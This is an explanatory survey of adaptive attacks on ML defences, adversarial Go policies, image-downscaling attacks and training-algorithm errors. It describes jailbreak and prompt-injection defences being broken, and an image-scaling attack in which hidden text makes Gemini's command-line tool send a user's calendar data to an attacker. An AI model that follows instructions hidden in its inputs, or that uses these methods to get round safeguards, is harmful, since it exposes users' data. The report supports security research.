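Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose inventors had claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The team's new attacks defeated six of these completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and one partly, reducing it to 55%. Some inventors had combined their defence with adversarial training, but these figures are for the defence without it.

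The two defences without hidden gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The standard form kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to about 8/255, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing to contradict its inventors' results. They left out two defences with mathematical proofs of robustness. Such certified defences guarantee that no attack can alter the label with a change below a certain size. However, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the certified sizes are typically smaller than changes that people already cannot see, and the computation is heavy.

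Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences whose inventors tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences, each illustrating a different idea, from three leading conferences and defeated them all with well-known tools. Many of the inventors had reused an attack designed for someone else's defence without adapting it to their own. Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues contacted all the inventors, and everyone who replied agreed that their attacks worked.

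One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, deliberately blocks gradients by keeping the k largest values in each layer of the network and setting the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values survive, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient at a single point doesn't show which direction increases the loss. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a published accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed the loss by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image, and their 100-step attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%. The defence had made adversarial training less effective, probably because the abrupt changes in loss had also hindered the attack used during training, which then produced poor examples to learn from.

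In the most recent round, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team, which includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They tested the defences against two kinds of attack: jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce content that its developer forbids, and prompt injection, in which text in the data a model reads acts as an instruction. The inventors of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero.

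Text is harder to search than images because words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, and a small rewording may change the model's response unpredictably. Gradient attacks on text are therefore unreliable. Nasr and colleagues mostly used a loop in which one language model proposes a text, the defended system responds, a scoring program rates the response, and the best attempts guide the next proposals. They adjusted the scoring for each defence. They also checked the successes by hand, because the search sometimes found texts that scored highly without breaking the defence.

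| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (three tested) | Extra instructions steer the model towards the user's request or away from harmful ones | Above 95% for all three |
| Training (three) | Developers train the model further on examples of attacks | 96–100% |
| Filtering (four) | A separate model screens what goes in or comes out | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
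| Secret knowledge (two) | A hidden check, unknown to the attacker, shows whether a text has diverted the model | 95% for one, every trial for the other |

The defences were tested on different benchmarks, so the percentages do not rank them. Comparing the results with those the inventors reported is more informative. One of the trained models had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but let through 96% of the adaptive ones. It failed because its developers had prepared the training attacks in advance instead of renewing them as the weights changed. Filters failed because many of the successful texts looked harmless, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also have stopped a good deal of ordinary text. Keeping a check secret helped little, since an attack made without any knowledge of one hidden check still succeeded 76% of the time.

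People did better than the programs. More than 500 contestants competed for $20,000 in prizes over 40 challenges, and together they beat every one. On a subset that the automated search also attempted, the search succeeded in 69% of cases and the contestants, taken together, in all of them. The reverse was true for image classifiers, because a gradient attack needs little compute and finds changes that no person would. A defence for a language model can therefore pass every automated test and still be broken by a patient person. The same gap between fixed and adaptive tests affects other parts of machine learning, including privacy audits, whose results also depend on the strength of the attack the auditor tries.

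### The Go programs

The defences in these rounds protected systems that people still outperform in some respects. Go is a good test of whether better systems are harder to fool. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, plays far better than any human. It has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and it uses this network to search ahead. KataGo learned by playing against itself, which resembles adversarial training because each side gains from the other's mistakes. Simplified versions of self-play provably arrive at a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

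Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could consult the copy's network on any position, but had no access to the weights. It soon found a way to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game with KataGo behind on points. The program won 99.9% of games this way against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. A hand-written rule about passing stopped the trick, and the attacking program lost its next 1,000 games.

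Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the patched KataGo and obtained a different attack. The new program steers play so that KataGo builds a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. The attack won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players. More search helped, but KataGo without the patch still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a fast home computer.

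The attacking program plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it beats KataGo, a program that defeats champions. Finding the weakness took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it had gone unnoticed through three years of heavy public use.

The attack also worked against Go programs built by other teams. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player as weak as the attacking program should win no games at all. Stronger evidence came from human players. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the game records and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer assistance. The researcher won even after giving the program nine free stones, a advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Others used the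 strategy to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. These programs have different developers and separate weights but share a method, so the ring attack is an unusually clear example of an algorithm-level vulnerability.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attack then stopped working. After further training, the attacking program won 47% of games against the May 2023 version of KataGo, which searched 4,096 positions per move. It still won by capturing rings. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists immunity to the attack as an open problem.

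Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, retested that defence and tested two of their own. By then KataGo's developer had been adding positions from newly discovered attacks to its training data for more than a year. Against the May 2024 network, a new ring attack won 56% of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. A different kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and the rules then forbid it to recapture, won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 positions per move. Finding this second attack took 6% of the computation used to train KataGo.

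Adding positions by hand covers only attacks that somebody has already found. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained an attacker and a defender against each other in turns for nine rounds. The final defender beat every earlier attacker, but the last attacker still won 42% of games when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move. A new attacker that had not trained in the intermediate rounds used less than 5% of the defender's training computation. It won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. To a human player, the attacks look like minor variations on one ring of stones, but the defender had apparently learned each variation separately instead of the general rule.

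KataGo's developer had suggested that the type of network might be at fault, because it builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods and so might fail to track a long ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a strong Go program on a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant points directly. It lost 78% of games to a ring attack adapted to it and 2.5% to the original attack, so the older type of network does not seem to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it, but they did not test strong programs trained in another way.

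Their newest KataGo network dates from May 2024, so later versions may be more resistant. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists the exploits among the imperfections of such programs, but it relies on the earlier papers and includes no new test.

### AI agents that break defences

In the Go experiments, a program found the flaw once people had designed the training. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that the design work could be automated too. No single strategy had beaten all thirteen defences they tested, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Within a year, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) showed that part of the work could be. Its tool still relies on published attacks designed by people, which it breaks into parts and recombines to find what works best against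 a given defence. On ten of the 24 defences tested, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than the standard automated test, and on the others it did about as well or better.

AutoAdvExBench measures how well AI agents can defeat defences without human help. An agent receives the paper that describes a defence, together with its code, and has to produce pictures that defeat it. A program can check the result by measuring the classifier's accuracy on those pictures, so no person has to judge the attack. To build the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues searched about 612,000 papers and picked out 211 varied defences with public code. They could run the code for only 46, mainly because the rest needed obsolete libraries or lacked instructions. The benchmark contains 51 versions of those defences written by their authors or other researchers, and 24 that teachers had rewritten as clean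 exercises.

In the first results, from March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the real defences. By July, Carlini and colleagues could break 37% of them, and 87% of the exercises, by combining several agents. Performance on the exercises was a poor guide to performance on the real defences. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and its later Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the exercises, 75% and 79%, but 13% and 30% of the real defences. A large part of the difficulty was evidently untangling other people's research code, which the newer model did better. Agents have advanced a good deal since mid-2025, so these scores probably understate what they can do now.

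Some of the 46 papers already had published refutations, which a model could have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues tested for this by giving an agent the relevant attack paper, and its success hardly changed. A more serious limitation is that the benchmark sometimes tests a simplified version of a defence or uses settings that do not suit it, so a successful attack does not prove that the method itself is broken. In March 2026, according to *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised attack algorithms for language models that outperformed the existing ones.

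AI agents also find ordinary software bugs, which are usually then patched. When a defence is broken, however, its users still have the original weakness and no patch to install.

### Worst-case tests and ordinary attackers

Adaptive tests assume an attacker with skill, time, computing power and often a full copy of the system. Many real attackers have less and succeed with simpler methods, as the early spammers did. One can therefore object that worst-case tests measure the wrong thing. A filter that stops well-known, copied attacks still helps a company that mostly faces those, even if a research team could defeat it in a week.

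Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They consider filters useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers, and they tested whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. But they dispute what an inventor may claim for such a defence. Encryption can also be broken with unlimited computation, but breaking a good cipher would take more computation than anyone has. A defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours offers nowhere near that much protection, and a report of near-zero attack success misleads anyone deciding whether to rely on it.

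The objection also depends on the assumption that strong attacks will keep requiring a lot of resources. In Go, finding the attack took more than 2,200 days of computation on a high-end graphics processor, but a person could then use it without a computer. The contestants who beat all 40 challenges did so by typing into a web page. Once someone has found a reusable attack, unsophisticated attackers can use it too, and AI agents make such attacks easier to find.

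Not every attack can be reused in this way. The attack on k-Winners-Take-All needed about two million calculations for each new picture. The agents that Jain and colleagues tested almost never failed on an attacker's first attempt, so a service that notices repeated attempts and cuts them off might still be protected by a defence that a persistent attacker would beat. That depends on how much effort a break takes, which most of these tests leave out. Tseng and colleagues are an exception. They give each attack's computation as a share of the defender's, and even their most durable defences took much less computation to break than to build.

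## Image resizing: a flaw in shared libraries

A vision system usually shrinks a photograph before analysing it, because most image networks accept only the picture size that their designers chose before training. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, checked nine popular networks and found a fixed size in every one, such as 224 by 224 pixels for ResNet. Cameras rarely produce pictures of the required size. For example, NVIDIA's sample self-driving models took pictures of 200 by 66 pixels, which none of the cameras NVIDIA recommended for them could produce. Newer models that read both images and text are often more flexible about picture size, but the services built around them may still shrink large uploads.

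Developers usually shrink images with one of a few shared libraries instead of writing the code themselves. Several of the methods in those libraries ignore most of an image's pixels, so an attacker who controls the rest controls the image the model receives.

### What correct shrinking requires

Suppose a program shrinks a picture from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 128 by 128. A stripe pattern needs at least two pixels for each light-dark cycle, so a row of 128 pixels can show at most 64 cycles, while the original row could show 512. This limit follows from the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, by which samples capture a signal unambiguously only if

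sampling rate ≥ 2 × highest frequency in the signal.

If a program ignores the limit, the finer detail reappears in the small picture as a pattern that was never in the original. This is called aliasing. For example, if a picture's columns alternate between black and white, a program that keeps only every eighth column produces a solid black or solid white picture, because those columns are all the same colour. To get the correct result, an even grey, the program has to blur the stripes first, so that each new pixel is an average of the area it replaces.

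Shrinking methods do the averaging with a kernel, a small window of weights that moves across the original. Let σ be the width of the kernel in pixels, and β the scaling ratio, which is also the distance the kernel moves between one new pixel and the next. If σ is smaller than β, the kernel jumps over some pixels entirely. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, identified this as the root cause of the flaw. For a square picture, the share r of pixels that can affect the result satisfies

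r ≤ (σ / β)².

In the example, β is 8. Nearest-neighbour shrinking copies a single pixel for each new one, so σ is 1 and the program reads 1/64 of the picture (16,384 of 1,048,576 pixels, or 1.6%). Plain bilinear shrinking takes a weighted average of the four closest pixels, two along each axis, so it reads at most 6.25%.

Bilinear scaling can use an even smaller share of the picture when the ratio β is an odd whole number, because the kernels in OpenCV and TensorFlow then put all their weight on a single source pixel for each output pixel. At a ratio of 9, they use only 1.2% of the picture. An attacker can set the ratio by choosing the size of the uploaded image.

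### Hiding one picture inside another

When a nearest-neighbour program shrinks each 8 by 8 block of a white picture to one pixel, it reads only one of the block's 64 pixels. If an attacker blackens that pixel, the block still looks almost white to a person, but the new pixel is black. By repeating this across the picture, the attacker can draw anything in the small version. If the program averaged all 64 pixels instead, one black pixel would lower the new pixel's brightness only from 255 to about 251. To make the new pixel black, the attacker would have to blacken the whole block, which anyone could see.

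For kernels that mix several pixels, the attacker solves an optimisation problem. Let S be the picture that people should see, T the small picture that the model should receive, and Δ the change to S:

minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to every pixel of shrink(S + Δ) being within ε of T.

Shrinking an image only involves multiplication and addition, so standard software can solve for the attack image. Unlike the adversarial examples described earlier, the attack's formula contains no model, gradient or training data. Even a classifier that resisted every adversarial example would still fail, because the resized image it received would be an ordinary picture of something else.

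Xiao, Li and colleagues first described the flaw in December 2017, in *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*. They made a picture of sheep that Caffe, then a popular machine-learning framework, shrank to a picture of a wolf. They found that the default shrinking methods of Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch were all vulnerable. They suggested bicubic shrinking, which reads four pixels in each direction, as a more robust choice, but the 2019 attack by Xiao and colleagues worked on it too.

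The 2019 work automated the attack and tested it on commercial services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent. The researchers did not know how these services shrank uploads, but there were few plausible settings, and at most 150 test pictures were enough to identify the ones in use. They then hid the same sheep in 935 unrelated photographs. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every photograph as a sheep or goat, and Azure tagged more than 60% of them "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. After the researchers reported the problem, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed it and were working on fixes, while Microsoft acknowledged it and was discussing solutions.

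The attack can also corrupt training data. People who check a dataset look at the full-sized pictures, but the model learns from the small ones, so an attacker could add pictures of sheep that turn into wolves when resized but are still labelled as sheep. Xiao and colleagues had no evidence that anyone had done this.

### Why one library was mostly safe

Quiring and colleagues read the source code of OpenCV 4.1, TensorFlow 1.14 and Pillow 6.0, a general imaging library for Python. They found these kernel widths:

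| Method | OpenCV | TensorFlow | Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2 × β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4 × β |
| Lanczos | 8 | not offered | 6 × β |
| Area | β | β | β |

OpenCV and TensorFlow kept most kernels at a fixed width however much the image shrank. Their nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic methods therefore skipped pixels once the scaling ratio exceeded the kernel width. Pillow widened its kernels as the ratio increased in every method except nearest-neighbour. Area scaling, which averages the pixels in each block, was safe in all three libraries.

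With Pillow's bilinear method, 87% of the attack pictures still shrank to something that a classifier recognised as the attacker's target, but the attacker had to alter so many pixels that the hidden picture became visible. In a study, 36 people always spotted it in pictures made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods. For OpenCV and TensorFlow, they missed most of the hidden pictures at scaling ratios above 5. Xiao and colleagues had counted Pillow's bilinear method as vulnerable, but they judged success by numerical limits and the classifier's output, without asking people what they saw.

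Pillow 6.0 defaulted to nearest-neighbour, its only unsafe resizing method, when a programmer called the library directly without specifying a method.

OpenCV and TensorFlow implemented fixed-width shrinking separately and correctly, so the flaw lies in the method. The case is less clear-cut than adversarial examples, though, because bilinear shrinking can be made safe, as it is in Pillow. Under the CVE Program's rule about methods that can be used securely, each unsafe library could reasonably count as a separate vulnerability.

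### Wrong scores with no attacker

Aliasing also distorts ordinary research. Developers of image generators often compare them by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated pictures is from a set of real ones. The program shrinks or enlarges all the pictures to 299 by 299 pixels, passes them through the Inception network, and summarises each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of the network's outputs. The score is

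FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ ),

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Lower scores are better, and two identical sets score zero.

*On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) compared a set of real face photographs with itself, shrinking one copy with Pillow's bicubic method and the other with various methods. Pillow's bilinear method gave a score of 0.64. The fixed-width bilinear methods of TensorFlow and PyTorch gave 4.34 and 4.36, and nearest-neighbour gave 7.43. Competing generators typically differed by less than 1 on these faces, so the choice of library could affect the score more than the choice of generator. The small gap between Pillow's two methods suggests that widening the kernel affects the score more than changing its shape.

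The error is largest when one team publishes statistics for the real pictures and another measures its generator with a different library. StyleGAN2, a well-known face generator, scored 2.98 when Pillow's bicubic method shrank both the real and generated pictures, and 7.45 when TensorFlow or PyTorch shrank only the generated ones. Shrinking both sets with the same fixed-width method gave 2.75, which made the generator look slightly better than it was. In other tests, the resizing method changed which version of a model scored best.

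### Hidden text in AI assistants

The early attacks replaced one object with another. An attacker can instead hide a written instruction in an image for a model that reads text, and the model may follow it because it does not reliably separate instructions from data. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes such attacks on Google's Gemini command-line tool, Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web and programming interfaces, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent from another company. The researchers altered dark areas of a picture so that black text on a red background appeared only after the picture was shrunk.

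In the most serious case, a user gave the command-line tool a harmless-looking picture. Text hidden in the picture made Gemini send the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address through Zapier, a service that connects applications. The tool showed no preview of the shrunken picture, and Vertex AI Studio showed only the full-sized one.

The post includes no replies from Google or Genspark, and this report has only second-hand accounts of Google's position. According to AllMind's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a summary of a news report, Google acknowledged the findings but denied that they amount to a vulnerability in the tool's default, secure configuration, arguing that users must override safety settings for the attack to succeed. The notes to an episode of the podcast Daily Security Review give the same argument.

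The calendar theft did depend on a setting that approved every action without asking the user. But according to Trail of Bits, this setting was part of the default configuration for Zapier, so a user could have had it on without deliberately turning off a protection. Google's argument also covers only what the model could do with the instruction, and doesn't explain why the model received a different picture from the one the user saw.

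In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) later used the target model's responses to refine the hidden content. They reported success in 84.5% of attempts, compared with 32.1% for static attacks.

### Repairs and their limits

The direct fix is to blur the image before shrinking it, with a kernel at least as wide as the scaling ratio. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reports that this filtering, known as antialiasing, makes the attacks ineffective. However, altered pixels still contribute a little to the average, and Quiring and colleagues found that these traces sometimes caused a classifier to mislabel the original object.

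They therefore proposed a second defence, which alters the image before it is shrunk and works with any shrinking method. It replaces each pixel that the method will read with the median of its neighbours, excluding any neighbours that the method will also read. An attacker would have to change about half of the neighbouring pixels to control the median, and such changes are easy to see. The defence withstood adaptive attacks, but its running time grows with the square of the scaling ratio.

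Neither repair detects attempted attacks. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) tested detectors that look for the regular spacing of altered pixels. These caught every image whose whole content changed when it was shrunk, until the attacker adapted to them. Detectors that compared individual pixels did slightly worse against non-adaptive attacks but withstood adaptive ones, so the paper recommends using both kinds of detector.

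Two results from 2026 show limits of filtering. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) hid text in the broad light and dark areas of textured scenes such as foliage. Four commercial models missed the text at 512 by 512 pixels but often read it after Lanczos shrinking to 64 by 64. At that ratio, the Lanczos kernels in the table above use every pixel, so the attack does not depend on skipped pixels. It succeeded on average 58.75% of the time at 64 pixels but only 5.6% at 336, and it changed what web-browsing agents did in about 4% of trials. For now, it mainly threatens systems that shrink images drastically.

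The second result is that resizing can remove details a person would see in the original picture. Area shrinking turns a block with a black left half and a white right half into the same grey as its mirror image. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) used this loss of information to build pairs of visibly different pictures that become identical, bit for bit, before they reach the model. The two pictures in a pair have opposite correct answers to the same question, so no model can get both right except by chance. Their method could produce such pairs for 17 of 20 resizing configurations. Filtering stops an attacker from secretly inserting a picture, but it cannot preserve all the detail when a million pixels are reduced to 16,384.

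Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. If a service must shrink them, it should show users the version that the model receives, including in command-line tools. A preview would expose hidden text and missing details, but only if someone looks at it, and nobody does in an automated pipeline. The firm's strongest recommendation is to require the user's confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

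### Why the old defaults lasted

Safe methods existed before the attack did, but they need more computation. At a ratio of 8, area shrinking reads 64 times as many pixels as nearest-neighbour. The extra work is small compared with running a large neural network, but it can matter in a system that has to respond in real time. Averaging can also blur away detail that a classifier needs.

Compatibility probably also mattered. The StyleGAN2 scores show how much a different resizing method can change a result, so changing a library's default would alter how existing models behave and make new measurements hard to compare with published ones. Adding an option avoids these problems but protects only programmers who know to use it. TensorFlow 2 has an antialiasing option, but Parmar and colleagues found that it was off by default.

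### Four dates

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| First described | December 2017, by Xiao and colleagues |
| First shown on a deployed system | August 2019, on the image services of Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent |
| First fix or mitigation shipped | Area shrinking was already available in OpenCV and TensorFlow by August 2019, and Quiring and colleagues identified it as a defence in 2020. TensorFlow 2 later offered antialiasing as an option |
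| Status in late 2026 | Fixable, but not fixed everywhere. Filtering stops the original attack, though deployed assistants were still open to it in August 2025. The hidden text of Zhao and colleagues survives filtering when the picture shrinks drastically |

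## Errors in training algorithms and the code copied from them

An error in a training method distorts a model's weights, rather than its input images as aliasing does. Three widely used methods have had such errors: Adam, the most popular method for adjusting a network's weights; gradient accumulation, which lets a computer with limited memory train with large batches; and GRPO, which trains models to reason. The errors are structural weaknesses, and the researchers who found them describe no attack that exploits them.

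### The gap in Adam's proof

Plain gradient descent uses the same step size η for every weight. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2014, adapts the step to each weight by keeping two running averages, one of recent gradients g and one of their squares:

m = β₁ × old m + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × g²

new θ = old θ − η × m / √v.

Dividing by √v makes the steps about the same size for weights with small gradients as for weights with large ones. The settings β₁ and β₂, both between 0 and 1, determine how quickly old gradients lose influence. With β₂ at 0.999, a common choice, v reflects roughly the last 1,000 steps. With β₂ at 0.95, which OpenAI used for GPT-3, it reflects about the last 20.

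Kingma and Ba published Adam with a proof that, on a class of simple problems, its average loss approaches that of the best fixed weights. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2018, posted online in 2019) identified a gap in the proof, which assumes that the effective step size, η/√v, never grows. Because v is a running average of squared gradients, it falls as a large gradient fades from the average, and the step size can then grow.

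The counterexample has a single weight x, which must stay between −1 and 1. The gradient is C on every third step and −1 on the other two, with C greater than 2. Over three steps the losses add up to (C − 2)x, so the best value is −1. With C = 3, β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, v settles at 8.21 after the large gradient and at 1.72 and 1.07 after the small ones. The large gradient therefore moves the weight down by 3/√8.21, or 1.05 step sizes, while the small ones move it up by 0.76 and 0.97. The weight rises by a net 0.68 step sizes every three steps until it reaches +1, the worst possible value. Plain gradient descent would move it down by three step sizes and up by two, and so toward −1.

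Reddi and colleagues proved that similar examples exist whenever β₁ is less than √β₂. Heilman and Mohanty (2026) point out in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* that the published settings for BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all meet that condition. They also extend the result to every constant choice of β₁ and β₂, with gradients no larger than 3, and to several related optimisers, including the newer Muon.

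These theorems do not show that large models train badly. Their examples are chosen after the settings are fixed, whereas other work cited by Heilman and Mohanty starts with a given problem and finds settings that make Adam converge on it. Some of the failures also do little harm. If C is barely above 2, the weight still drifts to the wrong end, but the extra loss averages only 2(C − 2)/3 per step. A more realistic worry is slow training on data in which rare batches produce large, informative gradients.

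The repair, AMSGrad, divides by the largest v seen so far instead of the current one. In the example, all three steps are then divided by the same number, so the large gradient outweighs the other two. AMSGrad needs no more time or memory than Adam, and it did as well or better in the first small tests. *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (Tran and Le, 2019) showed that AMSGrad's proof is also faulty, because it treats settings as equal when they are not, and supplied a new proof. The original proof for Adam makes the same mistake. Adam still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad.

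### Weight decay that misses its target

Adam's other flaw has a measurable cost. Engineers often pull weights towards zero during training, so that the model does not fit accidents of its training data. One way is to add a penalty to the loss:

L + (λ/2) × (sum of the squared weights),

which adds λθ to each weight's gradient. The other is to shrink the weights directly at each step:

new θ = (1 − λ) × old θ − the usual step.

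With plain gradient descent, an L2 penalty and weight decay are equivalent once the regularization coefficient λ is adjusted for the step size. Common libraries therefore offered only the L2 penalty, and often labelled it "weight decay".

An L2 penalty and weight decay differ in Adam because Adam divides the penalty's gradient by √v along with the rest of the gradient. Suppose two weights are equally large, but one typically has gradients of about 10 and the other of about 0.1, and the penalty adds 0.01 to each gradient. After the division, the penalty contributes about 0.001 to the first weight's step and 0.1 to the second's. The second weight shrinks about a hundred times as fast, although the engineer set the same decay for both.

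*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) moved the shrinking outside the division and named the result AdamW. On two collections of small pictures, AdamW cut the test error by about 15% relative to Adam with the penalty. It also made the best value of λ depend less on the step size, which made both easier to tune. Loshchilov and Hutter traced much of Adam's weaker performance on new pictures to the penalty. Other researchers had suspected that adaptive methods such as Adam were inherently worse at generalising.

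Programmers had added AdamW to TensorFlow and PyTorch by the time the paper's conference version appeared in 2019. Because AdamW is a separate optimiser, a program written to call Adam with a penalty does not switch to it automatically. The developers of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 chose AdamW. It may still be improved, as *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) reports steadier weights and gradients when the decay is adjusted further.

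### The average of unequal averages

Training on many texts at once takes a lot of memory. Gradient accumulation splits a batch of texts into pieces, computes a gradient for each piece, and combines the gradients before changing the weights. *Gradient accumulation*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind the Transformers library, gives the example of using four pieces of eight texts each in place of a batch of 32. The result should be the same as processing the whole batch at once.

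For a language model, the correct loss is

total loss over all tokens ÷ total number of tokens.

Many programs instead computed the average loss of each piece and then averaged those averages. Suppose one piece has 10 tokens with a loss of 4.0 each, and another has 90 tokens with a loss of 2.0 each. The correct average is (40 + 180)/100 = 2.2, but these programs would get (4.0 + 2.0)/2 = 3.0. Each token in the short piece counts nine times as much as a token in the long one, so the model learns too much from short texts. If the two losses were swapped, the faulty average would still be 3.0 but the correct one would be 3.8, so the result can be too high or too low. The two methods give the same result only if the pieces have the same number of tokens or the same average loss.

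According to *Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael Han, 2024), a researcher named Zhaofeng reported the discrepancy in 2021, and Benjamin Marie rediscovered it in October 2024. The Hans, who develop the training library Unsloth, split batches of 16 texts in several ways and found that training loss was higher when there were more pieces. The gap remained when others used more precise arithmetic, which was evidence against the popular explanation of rounding error. When the Hans removed the division by token count, the loss curves matched, which suggested that the denominator was causing the gap.

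They also compared the trained weights with those from an unsplit batch. The distance between the two grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of pieces increased, and the corrected method reduced the error more than tenfold. The error therefore reaches the weights, but these figures are little evidence of whether anyone would notice a difference in the model's answers.

The mistake was easy to make in Transformers because each model's code computed its own default loss on one piece of the batch at a time, without the token count for the whole batch. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) describes a correction within a day of the Hans' report, first for the most popular models, followed by a call for volunteers to extend it to the rest. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (muellerzr, 2024) summarises the Hans' findings as showing that the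 problem affected most training frameworks.

Some developers had already seen performance drop because of the error, without knowing the cause. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the training of an open language model, attributes such a drop largely to the averaging. The model's developers switched to summing the losses instead of averaging them, which also required a different step size.

This case is on the border between a flawed method and a flawed program. Gradient accumulation can be done correctly with a one-line formula, but the usual recipe included the faulty step. Programmers in separate projects followed that recipe faithfully, and a careful programmer would have made the same mistake by following it.

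### GRPO and the cheap long mistake

Reasoning models learn partly by trial and error. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to one question and a program checks each of them, typically giving a reward R of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 and used it to train its reasoning model R1-Zero.

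Leaving out a safeguard against overly large updates, the weight that GRPO gives to each token of answer i is

(Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R) ÷ (length of answer i).

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified a bias in each of the two divisions. Dividing by length spreads an answer's reward or penalty over all its tokens. If one wrong answer has 100 tokens and another has 1,000, each token of the longer one receives a tenth of the penalty that each token of the shorter one does. Training therefore favours longer answers among the wrong ones, and shorter answers among the right ones because each of their tokens receives more of the reward.

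Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. If the model writes eight answers to a question and four are right, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles every weight. If only one is right, the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the division roughly triples every weight.

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues argued that the length bias in GRPO's formula could account for part of the growth. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, their corrected version, which drops the standard deviation and divides by a fixed constant instead of the answer's length. Answers grew longer with both at first, but with GRPO they kept growing after the rewards had levelled off, while Dr.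 GRPO limited the growth. On test questions, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers and was about as accurate.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones when another small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was trained with GRPO's averaging. Hard questions may need longer answers anyway, so this difference in length is weaker evidence than a comparison of two formulas on the same task.

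The libraries responded in different ways:

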